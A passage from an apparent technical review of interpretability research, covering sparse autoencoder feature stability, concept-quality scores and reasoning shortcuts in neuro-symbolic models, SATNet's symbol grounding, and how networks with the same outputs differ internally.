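h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

The directions d are the same for every input, and most of the strengths z are 0 for any given input. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active directions small. The directions and their strengths are the SAE's *features*. A person or a language model then names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so human vocabulary is introduced after training instead of before it.

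If SAEs found the concepts that the network uses, training one again from a different random starting point should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs to maximise their similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7, both between the directions that detect the features and between those that reconstruct them. The SAEs shared 42% of their features in a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B, where the SAE had 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in each SAE did not appear in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear descriptions, so a single SAE is likely to miss concepts that a person would recognise.

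The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE's design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with other designs. Each row below describes a design with about 60 active features per input.

| Type of SAE | Variation explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
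|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that larger SAEs share fewer features, partly because the SAEs here are smaller. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the directions that reconstruct a feature. More training helped at first, but about 8% of TopK features still almost never reappeared after ten billion training tokens.

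Removing the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, but these features are not random. Together they spanned much the same region of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes, and neither pair is more correct. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 20 features in a two-dimensional region, SAEs found the region but recovered individual features poorly. If "pedestrian" and "red light" lay in such a region, one SAE might have a feature for each, while another might have two features that mix them.

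Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need more training data to learn repeatable features than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the full one but shared only 2% of its features. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%.

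Repeatable features could also be wrong, which is hard to check in a real network because nobody knows its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

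On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they kept some parts at or near random values. These versions scored almost as well on how easy the features were to describe (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The features could still have convincing descriptions, but few reappeared in other runs. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the network.

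SAEs of any design will miss some concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together. If an SAE is trained on footage in which every pedestrian is on a crossing, the reconstruction objective does not push it to learn separate features for pedestrians and crossings. Finding no "pedestrian" feature is also weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, since another SAE might have found one.

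SAE features are still useful for interventions, because researchers can remove them individually. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model that was told to give wrong "True" or "False" answers. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 22 of the top 200 features were on both lists. Removing 23 features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers on average, compared with 5.9% for the same number that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random features. Alignment with the probe is therefore only a partial guide to a feature's effect on the answer.

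### Present, linearly accessible, used, or none of these

The tests support claims of different strength, here for the concept "pedestrian" in one layer of a driving network.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Present | A readout predicts pedestrians in new frames, and it does much worse on a control task or on an untrained network |
| Linearly accessible | A linear probe does this even when pedestrians vary independently of red lights, crossings and other related concepts |
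| Used | Changing the concept in the activations changes the label as expected, and random changes of the same size do not |
| None of these | The probe fails, or its success disappears under the controls |

The lack of evidence in the last row does not show that the concept is absent, because the concept might be in another layer or in a form that the probe cannot read.

A linearly accessible concept is always present, but the network need not use it. Later layers can also use a concept that is not linearly accessible, for instance by combining several units non-linearly to recover it. The name given to an SAE feature is a hypothesis about which concept the feature represents, and researchers can test it with annotated images and interventions, as they would for any other direction.

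Which claim matters depends on what someone wants to do with the network. An investigator asking whether the car stopped because of a pedestrian needs evidence that the network used the concept of a pedestrian. The ambulance's designers need a layer from which they can reliably tell pedestrians from red lights, and they could build on it even if the original car never used the distinction.

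## Controlled experiments: concept quality on tasks with known concepts

When researchers generate a scene on a computer or combine two labelled digits, they know every ground-truth concept and can score a model's concepts directly. In a street photograph, it may be unclear whether a half-hidden figure is a pedestrian. Bortolotti, Marconato and their colleagues scored concepts against known ones in two sets of experiments, one for rsbench in 2024 and one for their work on learned rules in 2025.

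### Three scores

Both sets use the same three measures. The F1 score for a single class is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. *Label F1* is the average over the labels, and *concept F1* is the average over the concepts, or over the values of a concept, such as the ten digits. A perfect model scores 1. The score for guessing depends on the task. It is about 0.10 for ten equally common digits, but 0.50 for a yes-or-no concept that is present half the time.

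*Concept collapse* is

1 − p/m,

where p is the number of different concept values that the model predicts at least once on the test data, and m is the number of different values in the predictions and annotations combined. If the images show all ten digits but the model only ever predicts four of them, the collapse is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. In the driving tasks, each complete combination of the 21 concepts counts as one value.

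Collapse does not measure whether the predictions are correct. A model that confuses the digits one-to-one, for example by predicting 7 for every 3, has a collapse of 0 and can have a concept F1 of 0. Random predictions also give a collapse near 0, because a value counts as used even if the model predicts it only once.

### Five architectures on three tasks

For rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues trained five architectures on three tasks, ten times each with different random seeds.

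In *MNAdd-EvenOdd*, an image shows two handwritten digits, both even or both odd, and the label is their sum. Training includes only some of the possible pairs. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a network could report (8, 2) for every pair that adds up to 10 and never learn to read digits.

In *Kand-Logic*, each input has three pictures, each with three geometric shapes. The concepts are the form of each shape (square, triangle or circle) and its colour (red, yellow or blue). The label indicates whether all three pictures follow the same pattern, such as each containing exactly two shapes of the same colour.

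*SDD-OIA* is a computer-generated version of the dashcam task, with the same four actions and 21 concepts.

Two of the models are neuro-symbolic. DeepProbLog applies the supplied rule with probabilistic logic, and Logic Tensor Networks apply it with fuzzy logic. A concept bottleneck model learns the rule and receives concept annotations for a small set of examples, from 20 in Kand-Logic to about 700 in SDD-OIA. The other two models are black boxes trained only on labels. One is a standard convolutional network for images, and the other is a small network on top of CLIP, which was pretrained to match images with captions.

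Each cell below gives label F1, concept F1 and collapse, in that order. The last column gives label F1 on SDD-OIA under a changed traffic rule.

| Model | MNAdd-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.72 |
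| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 / 0.09 | 0.36 / 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.93 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.43 / 0.23 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog clearly learns a reasoning shortcut on MNAdd-EvenOdd. It nearly always gets the sum right, but its concept F1 of 0.06 is no better than guessing, and it uses only about half of the available digits.

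The comparison between architectures is less controlled because the models differed in their inputs or initial weights. In Kand-Logic, the neuro-symbolic and bottleneck models received each shape already cropped from its picture, while the black-box models received whole pictures. In SDD-OIA, the plain network started from random weights, while the neuro-symbolic and bottleneck models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

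### What the plain network's scores mean

The plain network's concept F1 on MNAdd-EvenOdd is 0.07, almost the same as DeepProbLog's. But its label F1 averages 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.38 across the ten runs, so some runs must have gone well and others very badly. Poor concepts are unsurprising in runs that failed to learn the task, and those runs do not count as reasoning shortcuts, which require correct labels. The averages do not show what the concepts were like in the runs that succeeded.

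Another rsbench task has the same problem. The input shows eight digits, and the model must predict whether the first two have the same sum as the next two, and whether the last four satisfy the same kind of equation with products instead of sums. The plain network had a label accuracy of 0.75 and a label F1 of 0.67. If one of the equations holds half the time, a model that always gave the same answer for that equation and was always right about the other would get exactly these scores.

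The readout is a more serious problem. Bortolotti and colleagues used TCAV and counted a concept as present in an image if the label's sensitivity to that concept was positive. But sensitivity measures a concept's influence on the label, not its presence. Suppose a network computes its score for "stop" as

2 × pedestrian + 2 × red light.

The sensitivity to "pedestrian" is then +2 for every frame, so this readout would detect a pedestrian even in frames of an empty street. Most networks are nonlinear, so their sensitivities vary from image to image, but a positive value still does not mean the concept is present.

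The readout's low accuracy suggests that it did not work. The appendix to rsbench reports the accuracy for every layer of the plain network, and nearly all the figures are close to chance. The exception is a second set of readouts for SDD-OIA, which had an accuracy of 74% in the last hidden layer. But their collapse there was 0.99, so they assigned very few different combinations of concepts. Always guessing the more common value of each concept can give an accuracy well above 50%. The table below uses the first set of readouts.

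| Task | Accuracy by guessing | First layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Kand-Logic | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| SDD-OIA | 50% | 48% | 49% |

The result for the first layer is the most informative. This layer does little processing, so its activations should still contain almost everything in the image, and even a linear classifier on raw pixels can recognise most handwritten digits. The 11% accuracy there must be a failure of the readout. Since the readout fails even where digits are easy to recognise, its failure in later layers is not evidence that the network has lost the information about them.

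The concept F1 of 0.44 on SDD-OIA is no more informative than the 0.07, because flipping a coin would also give an F1 of 0.44 for a concept present in 40% of scenes.

Noise in the readout also affects collapse. In the first layer on MNAdd-EvenOdd, collapse is 0.00, which is what random predictions would produce. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore attribute some of the low collapse of the plain network and CLIP to TCAV. Their appendix also describes the opposite error, in which the readout can merge concepts that the network distinguishes if a concept is not linearly separable. In the last hidden layer, the two sets of readouts for SDD-OIA have collapse of 0.43 and 0.99, although their concept F1 is nearly the same (0.44 and 0.42). Bortolotti and colleagues plan to replace TCAV with newer methods.

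A task with four handwritten bits, where the label is their XOR, illustrates how the same score can have different causes. DeepProbLog's label accuracy was 0.99 and its concept accuracy was 0.51, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 over five runs. Bortolotti and colleagues take this to mean that training has no preference between the correct concepts and the shortcut. A count of the solutions explains it more precisely. The model processes each bit separately, so it can flip any even number of bits and still get the XOR right. There are eight ways to do this:

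- One flips no bits and has a concept accuracy of 100%.
- Six flip two bits and have an accuracy of 50%.
- One flips all four bits and has an accuracy of 0%.

The small spread in DeepProbLog's concept accuracy suggests that every run consistently inverted two of the four bits, which an engineer could correct. If some runs had all the bits right and others had them all wrong, the average could also be about 50%, but the spread would be much larger. The plain network had a label accuracy of 0.98 and a concept accuracy of 0.46, but its concept accuracy may be near 50% only because the readout failed.

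### Shortcuts "across all models"

Bortolotti and colleagues report that the tasks induce reasoning shortcuts "across all models". This seems to contradict their view that the notion of a reasoning shortcut is not well-defined for purely neural models.

The statement can be literally true of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, at least in the runs where the predicted labels are correct. For the bottleneck model, it can mean joint reasoning shortcuts. For the plain network and CLIP, it can only mean that the predicted labels were fairly accurate and the readout scored poorly. CLIP on Kand-Logic fits this weaker claim best, because its label F1 of 0.99 shows that it learned the task. But its concept F1 of 0.32 is about what guessing would give for concepts with three values, so the low score may again be due to the readout.

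More recent comparisons do not necessarily settle the question, even when they include an ordinary network. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares seven models, including a baseline convolutional network, on five versions of the MNIST-Half task. All seven have access to the same constraints, so the baseline does not learn from labels alone.

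The design is still useful for separating ambiguity from other difficulties. The original task has four sums and two shortcuts. The second version adds 0 + 2 = 2, which already eliminates both shortcuts. The image of 0 must mean 0, so the image of 2 must mean 2, and the sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then determine what the images of 3 and 4 mean. Any remaining digit errors in that version would have to come from imperfect training rather than an ambiguous rule.

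### Changing the traffic rule

For SDD-OIA, Bortolotti and colleagues also tested all five models on 1,000 scenes under the ambulance's emergency rule. Developers can easily adapt a neuro-symbolic model to this test by replacing the rule and keeping the concept extractor. A plain network has no separate rule to replace, and the researchers do not explain how they signalled the emergency to it. If it kept applying the ordinary rule, it would stop at red lights and score lower even if its concepts were perfect.

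The plain network's label F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.47, while CLIP's fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. If both had applied the ordinary rule equally well to the new scenes, the change of rule would have lowered their scores by about the same amount, so at least one of them must have handled the new scenes differently from the old ones. CLIP's earlier training on a wide range of images may have helped it, whereas the plain network was trained on only 6,820 generated scenes. In that case, the gap would reflect robustness to unfamiliar images rather than concept quality.

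The concept scores do not predict the results under the changed rule either. CLIP has the lowest concept F1 on SDD-OIA (0.43) but the best score under the changed rule. The bottleneck model has the highest concept F1 (0.61) and the worst score under that rule, although its labels were also the least accurate to begin with. Five models are too few to show that concept quality doesn't matter for reuse, especially since the readouts for two of them are unreliable. But developers can't use this concept score to infer how a model will behave under a new rule.

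### The same digits with different labels

The 2025 experiments avoid the readout problem because every model has designated concept units. Bortolotti and colleagues trained bottleneck models without concept annotations, so the units had no predefined meanings. Before scoring, they used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one match between the learned and annotated concepts, so the score doesn't depend on which unit represents which concept.

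They also measured *rule F1* by translating the true concepts into the model's names for them, giving these to the learned inference layer, and scoring the labels it produced.

The most informative comparison uses two tasks with pairs of handwritten digits. In MNIST-Add the label is the sum, and in MNIST-SumParity it is whether the sum is odd. The same extractor reads each digit separately, and the training data include every digit pair. Under these conditions, MNIST-SumParity has many reasoning shortcuts but MNIST-Add has none, which is why *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) also uses MNIST-Add as a reference task.

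The table includes the ordinary bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning, which uses fuzzy logic and learns its rule as a truth table. It also includes a version of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilistic logic instead, and a self-explaining network, which must reconstruct the image from its concepts as well.

| Model | Sum: label F1 | Sum: concept F1 | Parity: label F1 | Parity: concept F1 | Parity: collapse | Parity: rule F1 |
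|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic version | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

The bottleneck model learned to recognise all ten digits without digit labels when it was trained to predict their sum, reaching a concept F1 of 0.99. When it was trained to predict the parity of the sum, its concept F1 was only 0.09. The digits are equally easy to see in both tasks, so the difference must come from what the model has to learn to predict each label. This is the strongest evidence in either set of experiments that the theory predicts what happens in training.

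On the parity task, a collapse of 0.80 means that a model used two of the ten available values, presumably one for even digits and one for odd. A model that did this perfectly would have a concept F1 of about 0.07, which could be mistaken for a complete failure to read the digits. The value for even digits would be matched to one digit, say 4, and would be correct for every 4 but would also cover 0, 2, 6 and 8. With equally common digits, its F1 would be 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3. The value for odd digits would also score 1/3 and the other eight digits would score 0, so the average would be (1/3 + 1/3)/10 ≈ 0.07.

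The rule F1 of about 0.5 has a similar explanation. Such a model uses only four of the 100 entries in its truth table, one for each combination of even and odd. Nearly all the true digit pairs lead to entries that training never determined, so the answers are right about half the time. The four entries that the model uses may be correct.

*Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a supplied rule, training networks to recognise playing cards from labels that depend only on the cards' values. In one version, every card has a unique value, and no reasoning shortcuts occur. In the other, a card's value is its rank times a number for its suit, so the 3 of clubs (3 × 2) and the 2 of spades (2 × 3) are both worth 6. Five runs with two cards reached the same label accuracy, but their accuracy on the cards differed widely because each run mixed up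 or merged different cards.

### From digits to photographs

Bortolotti and colleagues found the same pattern in generated scenes with two to four objects, where a logical formula determines which of three classes a scene belongs to. The bottleneck model had a label F1 of 0.99, a concept F1 of 0.19 and a rule F1 of 0.01. Its inference layer predicted the class accurately from the model's own concepts but was almost always wrong when given the true ones.

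On the real dashcam images, concept F1 was 0.43 for the bottleneck model and 0.44 for DeepProbLog, which had the traffic rules. Supplying the rules hardly affected this score, which agrees with the audit by Takemura and colleagues, in which the rules did almost nothing to determine the concepts. Collapse, however, was very different, at 0.06 for the bottleneck model and 0.88 for DeepProbLog. The bottleneck model predicted many different combinations of concepts and DeepProbLog very few, but they were about equally inaccurate.

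With real photographs, high concept accuracy can also be misleading. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines bottleneck models on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with annotated features. Many models learn from annotations that are the same for every bird of a species, even if a feature is hidden in the photograph. A model that predicts such annotations nearly perfectly has probably recognised the species and inferred the features from it. The audit also finds that accurate species predictions do not show that a model reasons with its concepts, since the accuracy can come from other information. It recommends training a separate classifier on the concept scores alone and reporting how much accuracy is lost.

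### When a combination is missing from training

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the bottleneck model on a biased version of the parity task, in which the first digit was never even when the second was odd. They then tested it on the excluded pairs. Some models received concept annotations, and some received rule supervision, which trains the inference layer on true concepts and their labels. The table gives the results with none or all of each type of supervision.

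| Concept annotations | Rule supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs | Rule F1, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

A label F1 of 0.01 is much worse than guessing. Every unseen pair has an odd sum, so the models must have classified almost all of them as even. Training did not determine the answer for these pairs, so a model could have got them right by luck, but the runs consistently produced the wrong answer. This fits simplicity bias, because subtracting the second parity from the first gives the right label for every familiar pair and, if a negative result counts as even, the wrong label for every unseen pair.

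Neither kind of supervision was enough by itself, as the theory of joint shortcuts predicts. With both, label F1 on unseen pairs reached 0.97, which also fits the theory if the rule supervision included those pairs. But rule F1 was still only 0.69 and varied considerably between runs, so Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the inference layer lacked the intended semantics.

### Remedies with and without a supplied rule

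Annotating every concept is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper remedies. Three of them need no annotations:

- *Reconstruction* requires the model to recreate the image from its concepts, which should discourage it from merging digits that look different.
- *Entropy maximisation* encourages the model to use all the available concept values about equally often.
- *Contrastive learning* encourages the model to give altered copies of one image similar concepts and to separate different images.

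Bortolotti and colleagues added these to the bottleneck model on the parity task, separately and together. None improved the concept F1 or the rule F1. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, so the model used more values, but they still did not correspond to the ten digits. More concept annotations improved all the scores. Rule supervision helped little, probably because parity has reasoning shortcuts even when the rule is correct. The results for the generated scenes were similar.

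A few labels can improve concepts much more when the rule is known. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested their prototype method, which classifies an input by its distance from labelled examples, on MNAdd-EvenOdd. With one labelled image per digit, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96. When they instead trained an ordinary extractor on the same images and more than 150 altered copies before the main training, the score was only 0.55 and varied widely. The prototypes influence every update, whereas an ordinary extractor can gradually lose what it learned from the labelled images once it starts training on sums.

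They also compared the method with older remedies on the same task, again using DeepProbLog.

| Remedy | Concept F1 |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.01 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 |
| Entropy maximisation and labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.98 |
| Prototypes, one label per digit | 0.96 |

Remedies that fail on their own can therefore work in combination. The labels fix the meaning of two digits, and entropy maximisation discourages the model from leaving the others unused. But the result depends on the model. With the semantic loss, which penalises concepts that violate the rule, all three older remedies together reached 0.35, while prototypes reached 0.98.

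The benefit was much smaller on real dashcam images. With 126 annotated frames, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16 and lowered its collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. The model merged fewer concepts but still identified them poorly. The starting score of 0.08 is far below the 0.44 that Bortolotti and colleagues report for DeepProbLog on the same dataset. The gap must come from differences in the set-up or in how the score was calculated, so concept scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

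All of these successes depend on the supplied rule. Once a few labels fix some of the digits, the known sums determine the others. A black-box network has no such rule for determining the rest of its concepts from a few labels.

### SATNet and the symbol grounding problem

A model that must learn concepts and a rule together may also learn neither. SATNet is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its developers reported that it solved 63.2% of Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the digits when placed after an image network. This seemed to show that a system could learn to read the digits and work out the rules of Sudoku at the same time, using only completed puzzles as labels.

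*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that SATNet's training had leaked the identities of the digits. The loss covered every cell of the completed puzzle, including those filled in at the start. For those cells, the correct answer is the digit in the picture, so the image network was in effect receiving concept annotations.

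Without the leak, the system solved none of the puzzles in ten runs, and the image network recognised digits no better than chance. The logic layer still solved 97.6% of puzzles when it received the digits as symbols instead of pictures, so the system failed because it could not connect the pictures to the symbols. This is known as the *symbol grounding problem*.

The system failed on its training puzzles too, so this is not a joint reasoning shortcut. Its concepts were poor because it had not learned the task, as in the plain network's unsuccessful runs on MNAdd-EvenOdd. A developer who looked only at concept accuracy could not tell this failure from a shortcut, which requires more informative labels or annotations to fix. A failure to learn may only require better training.

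Chang and colleagues showed this with a much easier test. The image network had to represent a single digit with ten variables, and the logic layer had to learn which output each variable corresponded to. SATNet's accuracy ranged from about 15% to 99% depending on settings such as the learning rates of the two parts. When they replaced the logic layer with two ordinary network layers, accuracy averaged 72%, and three of the ten runs failed completely.

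They note that a network can bypass the grounding problem in this test by learning the output labels directly. A plain network can therefore pass the test without forming the ten intermediate symbols.

Later work also suggests that SATNet's failure on Sudoku came from how it was trained. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) added, before the main training, a self-supervised stage in which a model learns from the images without labels. SATNet then reached full accuracy without any leaked digits.

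## Controlled experiments: networks with the same answers and different internals

Researchers need a list of ground-truth concepts to compute concept scores. Without one, they can still compare networks that give the same answers and test whether their internal differences have consequences. Some change a network's weights or activations, while others measure its performance on a task that its training did not cover.

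### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 59 if the total was 59 or more. The networks the researchers analysed most closely instead placed the 59 numbers around a circle and used one of two geometric methods.

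The *Clock* method adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The *Pizza* method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre of the clock at 15°, and so do the midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so the network can get the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

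For a candidate answer c, the two methods give the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w determines how the numbers are spaced around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when two numbers are exactly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and the full network made no errors.

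The method a network learned depended largely on its *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of the input. Networks with normal attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with fixed attention the Pizza. But many networks fit neither description. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of deeper ones did.

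If we took our list of concepts from the schoolbook method, it would include "the total before subtracting" and "the total is at least 59". Neither the Clock nor the Pizza needs these concepts, so both would score badly. Yet networks of both kinds correctly answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so an unexpected internal method is not a fault in itself. Noise could more easily change the Pizza's answer for nearly opposite numbers, but we can describe this weakness without any list of concepts.

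Later work questions how different the two methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. In one Pizza network, some neurons that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. These neurons narrow the answer down to about 15 evenly spaced candidates, and groups of neurons with other spacings narrow it further. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds a common structure across networks, though it covers only modular addition. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed a description we want, just as one tiny XOR network can have thousands of valid explanations.

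### Nearly the same predictions

Roeder and colleagues proved that if two classifiers give exactly the same probabilities and have enough labels, their last hidden layers are the same up to a linear transformation. Separately trained networks never match exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that close probabilities do not guarantee hidden layers that are similar up to a linear transformation. They measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

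The proof constructs two classifiers. In the first, each label has a vector in the last hidden layer, and inputs with that label cluster around the vector's direction. The second classifier rearranges the directions and moves each cluster along with its label. Every input is still closest to the correct direction, so only the small probabilities of the wrong labels change. Making the label vectors longer shrinks those probabilities towards zero, and the difference in predictions almost disappears. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew, but the correlation between the two hidden layers, after the best linear matching, never exceeded 0.001.

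Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network's last hidden layer had only two units. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. If the ten clusters form a ring, a linear readout for a concept that covers only trucks and ships would work in the first network but not in the second, because a single straight line can separate the two classes from the rest only if they are next to each other.

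This example is weaker than the theorem because the two networks' predictions were not nearly equal. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1. Most classifiers also have hundreds of units in that layer, which makes it easier to separate any given group of classes. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar last layers. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence limits how much the layers can differ if no label's probability is too close to zero, but the limit becomes very loose when some labels are very unlikely. None of these results shows whether a rearranged layer makes a network worse at anything.

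### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activation across all the pixels can also be displayed as a picture.

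One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The program then made random changes to the networks that generated the chosen pictures. One line of descent eventually produced a skull, though nobody had set a target in advance. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered design, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method. The retrained network's picture looks the same as the original.

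The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the bred network, the left and right halves match from the early layers onwards, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two halves match only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job, such as drawing each half of the skull, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

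To find out whether this matters, they used a *weight sweep*:

1. Choose one weight in the network.
2. Change it step by step, leaving all the other weights as they are.
3. Redraw the picture after each step.

In the bred network, changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that don't match any recognisable feature. Learning consists of changing weights, so Kumar and colleagues suggest that the bred network could learn to draw related pictures more easily. They also suggest that fractured internals could limit generalisation, creativity and continual learning in large models, but the sweeps do not measure any of these effects.

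Kumar and colleagues also judged by eye which changes were meaningful. They chose sweeps that showed each network at its best, though they consider them representative and released the full set. They raise the objection that the trained network might have tidy features spread across several units. To check, they looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred network still produced sensible variations and the trained one did not.

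The bred network may also have benefited from how it developed. Picbreeder repeatedly changed weights at random, and visitors kept the results they liked. This could have favoured networks in which such changes produce recognisable pictures, whereas gradient descent rewarded only an accurate copy. But gradient descent itself may not be the cause, because in an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues discuss, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced needlessly complicated networks when it had a fixed picture to copy.

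Two of the same researchers later helped develop a way to make trained networks more regular. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second network that tries to compress the first network's activations and then reconstruct them. The first network minimises

task error + λ × reconstruction error,

which rewards it for having activations that are easy to compress. When it learned to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, its hidden units looked more regular than those of a network trained without the extra term.

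The study also measured how quickly networks generalise. A transformer that learns division modulo 97 usually fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. In one typical run, it fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on new ones. With the second network, the median number of steps needed over eight runs was about 12 times lower. This supports the idea that regular internals help a network generalise sooner, but the extra term may help for other reasons. The comparison also excludes the computation used to train the second network.

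### Taxi routes and detours

Two networks that reproduce the same picture of a skull can't be compared on new inputs, but two networks trained on routes through a city can. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The networks learned to predict the next turn without a map. One was trained on the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, and another on random walks.

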